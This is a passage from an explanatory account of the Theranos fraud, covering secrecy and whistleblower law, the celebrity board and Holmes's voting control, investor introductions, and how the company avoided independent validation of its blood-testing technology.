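Before the trial, Holmes asked Davila to exclude evidence about the company's secrecy. Prosecutors wanted to show that she had fostered a culture of secrecy and made employees and others sign confidentiality agreements. They also wanted to show that Theranos restricted access to its laboratory areas and threatened or intimidated current and former employees. They argued that these practices served to prevent anyone from discovering the fraud. Her lawyers answered that the evidence merely showed a company protecting its trade secrets, and that if it were admitted, she would have to call experts to explain why each practice was proper.

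Davila denied Holmes's motion on 22 May 2021. He called the evidence "highly probative" of the alleged scheme and of the steps she took to continue it. He accepted that evidence of threats against employees might prejudice a jury, but not unfairly, because the threats were relevant to how she ran the company. He treated whether particular practices were justified as a factual dispute, which was not a reason to exclude the evidence.

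This pretrial ruling against the defence was preliminary, and Davila left Holmes free to object again if prosecutors failed to connect her personally to a particular practice. He did not find that any of the practices was improper.

The judge ruled separately on the altered Siemens analyzers. Prosecutors told him they would not argue that the alterations were wrong in themselves or violated industry standards. He barred them from saying that Theranos had "tampered" with the machines unless they could prove it with appropriate evidence. But he allowed evidence about what Theranos had and had not disclosed about the machines, so Holmes still had to defend what she told people about them.

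Some of the alleged secrecy was hard to explain by competition, because it was directed at a state inspector, not a competitor. Prosecutors said Balwani and others misled the inspector in December 2013 into thinking that the clinical laboratory was limited to a single area. It's possible that staff steered the inspector for legitimate reasons, such as avoiding disruption to laboratory work, as Holmes's lawyers suggested.

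Prosecutors had more trouble where lawyers had acted for the company. In 2015 David Boies, who represented both Theranos and Holmes, tried to stop the *Wall Street Journal* from publishing its investigation. Prosecutors wanted to use his efforts against Holmes. They argued that since she was his main contact, it was implausible that she had played no significant role. Davila held that her influence as chief executive was not enough to make her responsible for what Boies did. The rule protects defendants from guilt by association, but it also means that prosecutors may struggle to show who wanted secrecy enforced when a company uses lawyers to do it.

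### Secrecy inside the company

According to IPWatchdog, Theranos kept its teams apart under a strict need-to-know rule. The people who ran the machines did not know what the engineers might be doing to fix and improve them. New development projects kept employees wondering whether another team was making the real breakthrough. IPWatchdog's account draws on the book *Bad Blood* by the *Journal* reporter John Carreyrou and on an HBO documentary.

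This kind of separation makes bad news harder to interpret. A technician whose Edison fails quality control several mornings in a row has good evidence about that Edison, but much weaker evidence about the company if she knows that another team is working on a newer device she isn't allowed to see. The newer device may not have the same problem. Holmes also gave rousing speeches that pitted Theranos against its opponents, which would have encouraged staff to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

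Companies with working products also separate their teams. Apple is famous for it, and Holmes modelled some of her habits on its founder, Steve Jobs. But an Apple product eventually reaches customers, who can see whether it works, while the miniLab never reached any.

Keeping staff separated did not hide the problem from everyone. Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff saw enough to know that something was badly wrong, and former employees later described the machine's failure as an open secret inside the company. Theranos then depended on the confidentiality agreements these people had signed to keep them from telling outsiders.

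A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal her employer's private information. If she breaks it, the employer can sue her for damages or ask a court to order her to stop. The same agreement can seem to cover both the design of a sample cup and the fact that patients are getting wrong results. An employee who wants to report the wrong results has to guess which details a court would count as secret. She can ask a lawyer, but she may worry that telling the lawyer is itself a breach. Menell argues that employers use these routine agreements to discourage the people best placed to reveal illegal activity from doing so.

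### Threats against Shultz and Cheung

Shultz took a full-time job at Theranos after graduating from Stanford in 2013. On 11 April 2014 he raised his concerns with Holmes, and Balwani answered with a belittling email. Shultz resigned, and he also contacted regulators under a false name.

He and Cheung later became confidential sources for Carreyrou. In 2015, Cheung told the reporter that Theranos was running tests on modified commercial machines. By the company's reasoning, this was one of its most valuable trade secrets, but it was also what Walgreens and the investors most needed to know.

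Theranos's lawyers pressured both Cheung and Shultz. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit. Shultz ran up about half a million dollars in legal fees and believed for several years that private investigators were following him. IPWatchdog likewise reports that Theranos used private investigators and threats of "crushing litigation" to keep employees from talking to the press.

Suing Cheung would have been risky for Theranos, because the company would have had to tell a judge what its secret was, and her lawyers could have demanded documents about the machines. A threatening letter carried much less risk. It could also intimidate people even when the legal claim was weak, because a recent graduate cannot easily pay for the years of litigation it might take to prove she was right. Shultz and Cheung both eventually spoke out, but an unknown number of others may have stayed silent.

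### The whistleblower immunity of 2016

Soon afterwards, Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. President Obama signed it on 11 May 2016, and it took effect at once. Most of it strengthened the position of companies with secrets. For the first time, the owner of a trade secret could sue someone under federal law for taking it. Courts could also award extra damages of up to twice the owner's loss if the person had acted wilfully and maliciously.

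But section 7 of the Act also gave immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or in a court filing. Congress based the provision on an early draft of Menell's article.

The immunity protects a person from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law. To qualify, she must disclose the information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She can also include it in a lawsuit if she files the document under seal, so the public cannot read it.

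Menell proposed sending the secret to a trusted intermediary. An official could act on it without any competitor seeing it, and the owner would lose nothing it was entitled to keep. He also recommended that confidentiality agreements prominently mention the exception, since employees who have never heard of it are unlikely to rely on it.

The Act came too late for Shultz and Cheung, who had left Theranos in 2014 and faced its lawyers in 2015. When the Act became law in May 2016, the *Journal* had already published its investigation and federal inspectors had reported their findings.

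Even if the Act had been in force earlier, it would have covered only part of what they did. A confidential complaint to CMS about the laboratory could have qualified. Such complaints were one reason CMS sent its own staff to inspect Theranos in 2015 instead of leaving the job to the state. But the immunity would not have protected their conversations with Carreyrou, because a newspaper reporter is neither a government official nor a lawyer. The Act also refers to liability under trade secret law, so a company might argue that it was suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement instead.

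Five years after the Act, Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, still described whistleblower protections as "neither readily accessible nor certain". An employee in Shultz's position had to work out how anti-retaliation laws, trade secret statutes and general principles of contract law fitted together before speaking up. Rogal argues for a harmonized policy that would make it easier for employees of private companies to report wrongdoing.

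### Was trade secret law at fault?

IPWatchdog's commentary blames "greed, hubris and the overwhelming power of human denial". It argues that most companies combine secrecy with proper oversight, and that Theranos might never have happened if investors and business partners had been less credulous and had insisted on understanding the technology.

No trade secret law made Holmes mislead investors, and investors who cannot find out what they are buying can refuse to invest. But demanding answers did not always protect them, as PFM found when it sent Theranos questions and got false answers. An investor who is misled this way needs another source of information, most likely an employee. Good oversight therefore depends partly on whether employees can safely talk.

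Lobel worries that the 2016 Act protects secrecy too strongly, which she thinks can slow innovation and make it harder for governments to regulate for health and safety. The Act gave employees a narrow immunity for reporting crimes, but it also gave companies a stronger lawsuit to threaten them with, and a frightened employee might notice the threat well before she heard about the immunity.

Clearer protection for whistleblowers would probably have brought the truth about Theranos out sooner, and with less hardship for those who told it, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone acted. Menell recognises that an untrustworthy intermediary would be a problem, and a slow or overworked official would cause a similar one.

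Tyler Shultz's experience is the best evidence for the view that the fault lay in governance. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a Theranos director, so Tyler could take his concerns to a board member without going outside the company, but his grandfather sided with Holmes.

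## Why did a famous board not find the problem?

By 2014, nearly all of the other outside directors of Theranos had come to the company through George Shultz. Holmes got an introduction to him in July 2011 at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. Parloff (2014), in *A singular board at Theranos*, wrote that their meeting was scheduled for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, and that Shultz joined the board that month. Parloff thought the board might be the most illustrious in American corporate history, at least in terms of public service.

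### The directors

Twelve people sat on the board in October 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation.

| Director | Background |
|---|---|
| George Shultz | Former secretary of state, labor and the Treasury; former president of the engineering firm Bechtel |
| Henry Kissinger | Former secretary of state |
| William Perry | Former secretary of defense |
| Sam Nunn | Former senator, chaired the Armed Services Committee |
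| Bill Frist | Former senator and heart-transplant surgeon |
| Gary Roughead | Retired admiral, former chief of naval operations |
| James Mattis | Retired Marine Corps general |
| Richard Kovacevich | Former chief executive of the bank Wells Fargo |
| Riley Bechtel | Former chief executive of Bechtel |
| William Foege | Epidemiologist, former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
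| Elizabeth Holmes | Founder, chairman and chief executive |
| Sunny Balwani | President and chief operating officer |

None of the ten outsiders had run a clinical laboratory or a diagnostics company. Foege came closest, since the CDC operates public-health laboratories, but he was 79 and retired. *Theranos’ board* (Reingold, 2015) noted that Frist was the only medical expert with a current licence, and that nobody had formal expertise in accounting or auditing. By Reingold's count, six members had no medical or technology experience, and their average age was 80. A Theranos spokesperson replied that the board included an epidemiologist, a well-known physician and "a renowned engineer", presumably Perry, who had taught engineering at Stanford. The company also had a separate medical advisory board.

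Holmes told Parloff that she had wanted great strategists on her board because she was trying to change how the country delivered health care. Strategists made sense for a company that needed regulators to cooperate and hoped to sell to the military. But they were unlikely to ask for a laboratory's quality-control records or to know how to interpret them.

### A hundred votes a share

Early in 2014 Holmes expected to raise far more money than before, which meant issuing new shares and reducing her percentage of the company. According to the SEC, she persuaded the board and shareholders to create Class B shares, which carried 100 votes each and went only to her. Shareholders had a few days to consider the resolution. Afterwards she held just over half of the stock and more than 99% of the votes.

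If Holmes owns a fraction *p* of the shares, at 100 votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, she has 100*p* / (100*p* + 1 − *p*) of the votes. With half the stock, she would have 50 / 50.5, or about 99%. Half the stock would have given her roughly half the votes even without the new shares, so they mattered mainly for the future. She would keep a majority until her holding fell below 1/101 of the company, a little under 1%, and no realistic amount of fundraising would have diluted her that far.

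In a Delaware corporation such as Theranos, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. But whoever holds most of the votes elects the directors and can usually remove them without giving a reason. If the directors had dismissed Holmes, she could probably have replaced them with a board that would reappoint her.

The directors still had options that did not require outvoting Holmes. They could have asked for the laboratory's records, proposed hiring an outside expert, refused to support another sale of shares, or resigned. These steps would have been awkward, but a refusal from Holmes would at least have been informative. The law firm Haynes Boone, drawing on the *Journal*'s reporting, wrote that the board rarely questioned management and that Theranos reportedly asked directors who dissented to resign.

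Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested almost $6 million in Theranos, told the jury that Holmes was "obviously the visionary" and that her control of the company was a good thing, according to BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger’s Lawyer*. Many investors feel that way about founders, and they may be right when the founder is honest. Holmes kept her voting control until she gave it up in her 2018 settlement with the SEC.

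### What Mattis heard

Mattis met Holmes in 2011, while he commanded American forces in the Middle East. At a later event in San Francisco, she pricked his finger backstage and showed him a box-like machine. He thought something like it could help medics sort casualties. O'Brien and Iyengar, in *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*, reported his testimony that he wanted to run the device alongside the military's existing methods to see whether it was faster and more accurate. He said he wanted to know it worked "before I put my reputation on the line".

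The military had not compared Theranos's device with existing blood tests by the time General James Mattis retired in 2013. He joined the board anyway that July and invested $85,000 of his savings. When he asked Holmes why she wanted someone with no medical background, she said he could help her build elite teams.

At James Mattis's first board meeting, in October 2013, Holmes presented 89 pages of slides. One, titled "Validation of Theranos", included a quotation attributed to Johns Hopkins Medicine that called the technology "novel and sound". According to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*, Holmes said the machine could run more than 2,000 tests and that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" Theranos. Mattis found the endorsements reassuring because they seemed to come from respected outsiders, but he was hearing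 about them from Holmes.

He testified that he had assumed Theranos's results came from its own machine. MassDevice reported that on a visit to the company he saw its analyzer but none of the commercial ones. He said that knowing about those "would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly".

### Did Holmes tell the board about the other machines?

Holmes told the jury that the board had agreed to keep the altered analyzers secret. To support this claim, she said she had discussed with Nunn, who was also a Coca-Cola director, how Coca-Cola protects its recipe, according to *Holmes says she forged pharma reports—for all the right reasons* (2021). Reporters' accounts of her testimony differ. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes claps back against serious allegations about Theranos* reports her saying that Theranos told only the FDA about the move to laboratory testing.

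When Holmes's lawyer asked Mattis about "high-throughput devices", machines that process many samples at once, he seemed befuddled and did not recall the subject coming up, according to Lopatto (2021), *ELIZABETH HOLMES ‘WAS IN CHARGE’ OF THERANOS, SAYS GEN. MATTIS*. Dark Daily, a laboratory-industry publication, reported that Mattis said he and other directors were surprised in 2015 to learn that Theranos used competitors' equipment.

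Both witnesses had reasons to remember events as they did. Holmes was facing prison, and her defence would be stronger if the board had known about the problem. Mattis had lent his name to a failed company and would look better if nobody had told him. He was also recalling meetings from up to eight years earlier.

Two other directors, Roughead and Shultz, had testified in PFM's lawsuit in 2017, before prosecutors charged anyone. Bloomberg (2017) reported that Roughead knew Theranos sometimes used other companies' technology but learned the extent only from the press. Shultz had assumed that the company used its own technology. "I didn't probe into it," he said. "It didn't occur to me."

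Roughead's account partly supports Holmes, because it shows that at least one director knew about some outside machines. It also suggests how she and Mattis could both have been telling the truth as they remembered it. A director who heard only about a clever invention that Siemens must not copy would probably have taken it as good news. He would have learned something quite different from hearing that the company's own machine ran only 12 tests, but there is no good evidence that Holmes told the board this.

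### The question a banker asked

After the *Journal*'s article appeared in October 2015, Kovacevich wrote to Holmes and the rest of the board to ask whether Theranos ran its blood tests on the Edison. Holmes replied that the company was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework", which did not answer his question.

His question makes it harder to blame the board's failure entirely on its lack of scientists. A laboratory director would have known to ask for error rates and comparison data, and might have found the problem much sooner. But a retired banker, general or diplomat could have asked whose machines ran the tests. None of the available testimony shows a director pressing Holmes on this before a newspaper raised it, more than two years after the launch.

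### The military claims

Holmes used her connections with the armed forces long before Mattis joined the board. In 2010 she told Walgreens that military helicopters already carried the analyzer, the SEC alleged, and she told Safeway's chief executive that it was going to the battlefield. Investors later heard that the Defense Department had used the technology in Afghanistan and put the miniLab on medical-evacuation helicopters.

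Theranos's real military business consisted of three Defense Department contracts worth about $300,000 in total. The department used Theranos technology in a study of burns. Mattis confirmed at trial that the military had never fielded the Edison, installed it on an evacuation aircraft or used it to treat troops in combat.

The financial claims were even further from the truth. According to the Ninth Circuit, Brian Grossman of PFM testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him of $200 million in revenue from the Defense Department. That is more than 600 times the value of the contracts. On a December 2013 call with investors, which one of them recorded, Holmes said Theranos was doing "a lot of work" for special operations command on missions in remote areas.

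Having Mattis on the board must have made these stories easier to believe. An investor who heard that Theranos machines were in Afghanistan could see that a director had recently overseen the war there, and would naturally suppose that he knew about them. Mattis could have corrected the claim if an investor had telephoned him. *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial* (Liedtke, 2021) reports that in July 2013, while seeking clearance to join the board, Mattis wrote that the military might become a customer, "but likely not immediately, or in a big way".

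### How the board's reputation reached investors

Directors also introduced Holmes to investors. Don Lucas, a venture capitalist who chaired the board until January 2013, introduced her to his nephew Chris, whose firm invested more than $6 million, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

Kissinger's introductions brought in far more. *Net-Working the Upper Crust* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) recounts that Kissinger called Theranos a "terrific company" but also asked his estate lawyer, Mosley, to look into it and give an opinion. Mosley studied the shareholder agreements, the news stories and everything Holmes sent him, including reports with drug-company logos she had added herself. He wrote Kissinger an enthusiastic memo, then asked Holmes whether he could share it with other families. He introduced her to three rich families among his clients. The Waltons invested $150 million,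 and the Coxes and DeVoses invested $100 million each. Bloomberg put the total from Mosley's network at $370 million, more than half of what Theranos raised in those years.

Mosley was careful in the ordinary sense. He noticed an unusual clause that let the board set a value on an investor's shares and force a sale, and he got it removed for himself and his clients. A good lawyer can find that kind of problem by reading documents, but Mosley had no comparable way to find out whether the machine worked, because the documents about it came from Holmes.

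The DeVos family office had met Holmes too, and its chief executive emailed the family about her in September 2014, attaching *Fortune*'s cover story. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified that her team relied on the information Holmes gave them. Telecare Aware's *Theranos, The Trial of Elizabeth Holmes, ch. 7* quotes her on why they avoided probing too hard: "If we did too much, we wouldn't be invited back to invest."

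The article in that email was partly Holmes's work. She had given Parloff about ten hours of recorded interviews, according to Fortune (2021), and had suggested wording by email. For instance, she told him he could describe the analytical systems as about the size of a desktop computer. That described the miniLab, which was never used on patients' blood. When he asked why so many patients needed a needle in the arm, she cited trade secrets. He later wrote that he had missed red flags.

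Theranos put the *Fortune* article in the binders it sent to investors, along with the profiles from the *Journal* and *Wired*. A reader would probably have taken them for independent reporting. The journalists did choose their own words, but most of what they reported about the machine came from Holmes, so the *Fortune* story did little to corroborate her cover letter.

### Why the names added so little

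Suppose a competent examination of the Theranos device had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of finding the problem. If five people examined the device independently, the chance that all five would miss the problem is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 400. An investor who assumed that five eminent supporters had each examined the device independently would reasonably feel safe.

If only one of the five supporters examined the machine and the other four trusted him, the chance of missing the problem is still 30%. If each assumed that somebody else had examined it, the investor can learn nothing about the machine from the number of supporters.

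Theranos was close to this last case. Mattis trusted the drug companies and Johns Hopkins, as Holmes had described them. Kissinger relied on Mosley, who relied on the binder, and the families relied on both men. The board's fame helped make the company worth profiling in magazines, and the profiles made it look more credible to investors. Each of them could point to a reasonable ground for confidence, usually that someone respectable was confident, but none had seen the Edison or the miniLab tested by anyone Holmes did not control.

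### Were the directors victims too?

Young companies often recruit famous directors because a retired senator can explain how an agency makes decisions, and a former chief executive can get a meeting that a founder in her twenties cannot. Directors do not normally repeat a company's experiments, and Delaware law allows them to rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them.

Board members also lost money. Besides Mattis's savings, Kissinger invested $3 million, and Dark Daily lists $6 million from Bechtel. They would have been unlikely to invest if they knew the machine did not work. "Even the gullible aren't supposed to be lied to," Fortune (2016) wrote of everyone who had believed Holmes.

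This is a good defence of the directors up to the autumn of 2015, though a weaker one for George Shultz, whose grandson had warned him. It also makes Holmes's use of the board look worse. Court TV's *Elizabeth Holmes expresses remorse in her criminal trial* reports that she repeatedly testified she made most decisions with the help of other executives and a respected board. If she had withheld how little her machine could do, the board's agreement meant very little.

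The defence is much less convincing after the *Journal*'s article, when the directors knew what to ask. Roughead testified that even after the press reports, he did not ask Holmes directly whether the system worked. Each outside director received $150,000 a year, which may have discouraged them from challenging the company, although Mattis said he had offered to serve without pay.

By the end of October 2015 Theranos had cut the board to Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and David Boies. Holmes and Balwani were the executives whose honesty was in doubt, and Boies was the lawyer who had fought the newspaper for the company. Fortune (2015) reported that the new board announced it stood "wholeheartedly" behind the management. Theranos later recruited eight medical and laboratory experts to an advisory board, but that board could not dismiss anyone. Axios (2017) reported that, as of 20 March 2017,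 the company had still not commissioned an outside investigation into its technology or into whether it had misled investors.

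## How did Theranos avoid independent tests of its technology?

Drug companies were among the first outsiders with both the expertise to judge Theranos's technology and a reason to examine it closely. Several worked with Theranos on studies of the device in 2008 and 2009, and those whose opinions came out at Holmes's trial were unimpressed. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary of his testimony, a Pfizer representative found Theranos's answers to technical questions oblique, deflective or evasive. He said the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. Schering-Plough was also dissatisfied with a Theranos report and found Holmes "cagey". Celgene dropped Theranos to "stick with the gold standard".

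An investor could have learned a great deal from any one of these opinions. But a drug company that loses interest in a supplier has no reason to announce it, and Holmes gave everyone else a very different account of what the companies thought.

### The reports with the logos

In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens reports that reached favourable conclusions about the device and carried drug companies' logos. She called them "three independent due diligence reports on Theranos systems" and said they came from GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough, after those companies had done their own technical validation. Walgreens understood that Pfizer had either written or approved the report with its name on it.

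Holmes admitted at trial that she had herself added other companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written. The U.S. Attorney's Office said she also admitted strengthening the reports' conclusions shortly before sending them. Representatives of the companies testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor allowed Theranos to use their logos.

Holmes told the jury that she had added the logos to show that Theranos had done the work in partnership with these companies, and that she wished she had done it differently. There was some basis for this explanation, since Theranos had worked with drug companies, and the SEC accepted that a client had co-written one of the three reports that later went into investors' binders. But in the email to Walgreens, Holmes had said the reports were independent, which they were not if Theranos had produced them as a partner.

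Holmes was still sending the reports to investors in 2014. Mosley, the lawyer who brought in several rich families, described "a study report prepared by Pfizer" as the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability. Holmes also called it "the Pfizer report" in a 2013 text to Balwani about what to send investors. By then Pfizer had done no meaningful business with Theranos for about five years, and Theranos had earned nothing from any drug company since 2011.

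### What Walgreens and the hospitals could examine

Walgreens also hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to help it assess Theranos. In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou recounts that Hunter asked to see the company's laboratory and suggested comparing its results with those of Stanford's hospital. Holmes agreed to neither. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because executives feared losing the deal to CVS, a rival chain.

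This kind of comparison is simple. Each volunteer gives blood from a finger and from an arm, a different laboratory tests each sample, and someone independent compares the results. But the comparison could show only whether the results were right, so Hunter also needed to see Theranos's laboratory. Theranos might have passed by running the samples on another company's analyzer, as it later did for visitors, instead of its own device.

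Johns Hopkins also reviewed the technology, and Holmes cited the review in her criminal appeal. Prosecutors answered that Hopkins had never validated "the box" and had relied on information from Theranos. Holmes later showed her board slides saying that Hopkins had found the technology "novel and sound", which may well have been a fair opinion of that information. Immunoassays are an established method, and a reviewer could reasonably think that one would work in a small cartridge. But a director who saw the endorsement would naturally have taken it to mean that Hopkins had tested the machine.

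The Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group based in Ohio, announced a partnership with Theranos in 2015. The clinic later said its staff had not been able to evaluate the analyzers, but by then the announcement had linked its name to the technology.

### "Stealth research"

Theranos could have let outsiders judge its technology by publishing its data, without admitting anyone to the laboratory. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, searched for such data on 5 January 2015 in PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015), his article in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported that he found only two articles by Theranos employees, both unrelated to the company's blood-testing claims, although the company had appeared in at least seven news outlets.

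He used "stealth research" to mean research that its owners do not publish in peer-reviewed journals. BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science* quotes his complaint that such research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". He did not claim that the device failed. He considered Theranos one example among many, and thought such companies mainly wanted to develop products rather than report discoveries.

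Eleftherios Diamandis, who headed clinical biochemistry at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto, published a more specific criticism a few months later. He questioned whether Theranos offered anything new in speed, cost, comfort or the delivery of results. According to Dark Daily, he was also concerned that nobody had evaluated the system independently, and Plebani, who ran laboratory medicine at the University Hospital of Padua, took up this concern in an editorial. Without published results, other scientists could not compare the system with conventional machines.

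Theranos's response to Ioannidis did not include the missing data. He told The Stanford Daily that the company's lawyers had tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism. He declined, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos’ Research*.

Holmes gave a more considered answer in October 2015, when she told the *New York Times* that Theranos had never opposed peer review but had decided to send its studies to the FDA. FDA reviewers can usually examine a company's data more closely than a journal's referees do, so this was a respectable choice in principle. But The Verge's *Theranos doesn’t want its tech compared to other machines* (2015) pointed out that many companies also publish their trial results, either before or shortly after submitting them to the FDA. By that October, the FDA had cleared only one Theranos test.

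Ioannidis and colleagues later studied 47 health unicorns, companies that had reached valuations above $1 billion, to see whether Theranos was unusual. Of these, 18 were still unicorns and 29 had "exited", which usually means going public or being bought. MedCity News (2019) and Healthcare Dive reported the results.

| | Current unicorns | Exited unicorns |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
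| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 (56%) | 12 (41%) |

Citations are a crude measure of whether a product works. A good validation study may attract few citations, especially if it is recent, and a famous paper by a company's scientists may have nothing to do with what the company sells. Still, 22 of the 47 companies across both groups (47%) had no highly cited paper, which helps explain why investors could overlook how little Theranos published.

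Suppose that nearly all 47 companies had products that worked, and that every company with a failing product lacked such a paper. An investor who found no highly cited paper should then multiply the odds of failure by 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1. An initial 10% estimate of the chance that the product was failing would rise to about 19%. That is a good reason to ask more questions, but many investors would still have bought the shares.

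### What the FDA told Holmes

Theranos at first avoided FDA review by treating its assays as laboratory-developed tests. Research hospitals that used this exemption, for example to test urine on equipment validated only for blood, typically published their results, so other specialists could check them. But Stephen Master, a laboratory chief at Weill Cornell Medical College, told The Verge that some companies had seen a shortcut, because setting up a certified laboratory would let them make any test they wanted.

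Fortune (2015) repeated Holmes's argument that Theranos was exempt from approval because it ran most of its tests on analyzers that it built itself and did not sell.

In fact, Theranos ran most of its tests on machines it had bought, so the argument rested on the same false picture of the laboratory that Holmes was giving investors. The argument mattered most for the 12 tests run on the Edison and the 50 to 60 run on altered analyzers, because for these Theranos was not using other manufacturers' standard equipment.

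The SEC alleged that Walgreens and others warned Holmes and Balwani that the FDA might reject this approach. FDA officials did reject it, saying in meetings and letters that the analyzer and tests needed clearance or approval even if Theranos never sold them. Holmes agreed to submit every part of the system.

The laboratory kept testing patients in the meantime. Holmes told investors that the application was voluntary and that FDA approval was the "gold standard". Investors who heard only her account would probably have admired the company for inviting scrutiny it could have avoided. If they had known what the officials had said, they would have realised that the FDA could delay or block the business.

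Theranos also registered the nanotainer, its tiny blood container, as a Class I device in 2013. Class I is the FDA's lowest-risk category and did not require an inspection. The FDA later moved the container to Class II, which brings more oversight, and called it an uncleared medical device.

### An inspection without the Edison

A CMS spokesperson told The Verge (2015) that "CMS did not inspect the Theranos proprietary technology". The inspection documents that The Verge obtained did not mention it either. No federal official examined the Edison or the nanotainer between the launch in September 2013 and an FDA inspection in August 2015.

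The *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff in Normandy, one part of the laboratory, were told not to enter or leave during one CMS inspection. The inspectors toured the area with conventional equipment and never saw the Edisons. Prosecutors also said that in 2013 Holmes had directed regulators along a route that passed only other companies' machines.

Theranos replied that it had briefed CMS several times on its own technology and that officials had reviewed validation reports. Reading reports is part of an inspection, but James Nichols, a pathologist at Vanderbilt University, told The Verge that inspectors also tour the laboratory and talk to the people running the tests. They do this to make sure staff follow the written procedure. An inspector could not have learned from a report what happened when the Edison failed quality control during routine use.

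A new machine can escape inspection for an innocent reason. Ted Schutzbank, a laboratory director who also inspects other laboratories, said he would not check an instrument marked for research. But Theranos said publicly that it was using its technology on patients. CMS therefore had good reason to ask to see it, and may have been partly at fault for not doing so.

### Whose machine took the proficiency test?

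Proficiency testing makes it hard for a laboratory to hide a bad machine, because outsiders choose the samples. Federal rules also require the laboratory to handle these samples the same way it handles patients' samples. Otherwise it could give them special care or send them to its best machine.

A former employee told the *Journal* that Theranos had split some proficiency-testing samples in 2014 and run them on both its own technology and a commercial device. The results differed, and Theranos reported only those from the commercial device. The employee called this a form of cheating.

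Theranos said the February 2014 exercise was meant to check its commercial machines. It also argued that standard proficiency samples were unsuitable for its own technology, because suppliers often freeze-dry them or add preservatives. Nichols agreed that such processing can make some samples give different results on different instruments. But he said results from other kinds of samples can be compared across manufacturers, although few of these samples are whole blood.

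Instead, Theranos used an alternative assessment procedure. It collected a blood sample, ran it on a commercial machine and on one of its own, and recorded how closely the two results agreed. This is a sensible way to find errors when no suitable outside sample exists. But Theranos chose the blood, operated both machines and decided what to do if the results differed. Regulators had no independent correct answer to check the results against, so they had to rely on Theranos's records.

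Theranos chose this method itself, and there is no evidence that CMS objected. The company later pointed out that a December 2013 inspection report mentioned the method without criticising it. After the next inspection, Theranos also emphasised that CMS had made no findings on the alleged cheating or on the claim that the company had hidden the laboratory containing its own technology. The lack of findings is some evidence in Theranos's favour, but does not show that CMS investigated those allegations and rejected them.

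Theranos advertised that it posted its proficiency results on its website. If these were the results it had sent to the outside organisation, good scores showed that its staff could operate commercial analyzers. But a customer could easily have taken them as proof that the fingerprick technology worked.

### The herpes test

On 2 July 2015 the FDA cleared a Theranos test for antibodies to herpes simplex virus type 1 (HSV-1). Innolitics' *Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The test was for sexually active people and expectant mothers, and it could run only on the TSPU, Theranos's own small analyzer. It reported whether antibodies were present, not how many. Small errors matter less in such a test, unless a sample is close to the cutoff between positive and negative.

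The evidence for the test was respectable. Theranos tested 100 blood samples that the CDC had already characterised, and its results agreed with the CDC's on all of them. Innolitics also lists studies of stored samples from 558 people. Among sexually active adults, the test detected 95.1% of positive cases and gave a correct negative result for 97.4% of people without antibodies. Among pregnant women, the figures were 97.9% and 95.2%.

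The FDA clearance involved real outside scrutiny and showed that Theranos's analyzer could run at least one test well. It also weakened the company's case against proficiency testing, because Theranos had accepted samples from another laboratory when it sought the clearance. The Verge could not establish whether those samples contained preservatives.

The FDA had reviewed one test, an immunoassay, which was the only type the Edison could run. Its decision did not cover sodium, blood counts or any of the other 200 or so tests Theranos offered.

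The cleared procedure also shows how far Theranos was from running a full range of tests on a few drops of blood. Staff collected 160 microlitres of blood from the finger. In the laboratory version, they spun it in a centrifuge to separate the plasma, then used a hand-held pipette to put 30 microlitres of plasma into a cartridge that ran a single test. Plasma makes up roughly half of blood, so one collection would yield about 80 microlitres of plasma, enough for two cartridges. Other tests might have needed less plasma, and a different cartridge might have combined several tests, but the FDA had not cleared a cartridge that combined them.

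Theranos (2015) announced that the decision provided "independent validation" of its fingerstick technology and the system that ran the test. Later in the press release, the company accurately limited the clearance to "use with this test method". It again called the review voluntary, and journalists repeated this. Two weeks later the FDA allowed the same test to be run outside of laboratories, and Holmes told Fortune (2015) that this was "a milestone in bringing our technology" to doctors' offices and hospitals.

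Ioannidis congratulated Theranos on the clearance. But he still wanted the company to make its full information available, Grens reported in *FDA OKs Herpes Blood Test*.

Theranos stopped running patients' tests on the Edison at about the time the FDA cleared the herpes test. In a written explanation that became a trial exhibit, Theranos said it moved to other machines for business reasons while it brought its manufacturing into line with FDA quality rules. It said the change was unrelated to accuracy and that it planned to bring the devices back once it had more clearances.

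### Refused, narrowed or never carried out

Theranos refused Hunter's request for a comparison with Stanford. The refusal should have worried Walgreens, but an investor in 2014 was unlikely to hear about it. The investor could see that a national pharmacy chain had signed a contract, and could presume that the chain had first satisfied itself that the machine worked. Walgreens's decision to go ahead without the comparison therefore made Theranos look as though it had passed.

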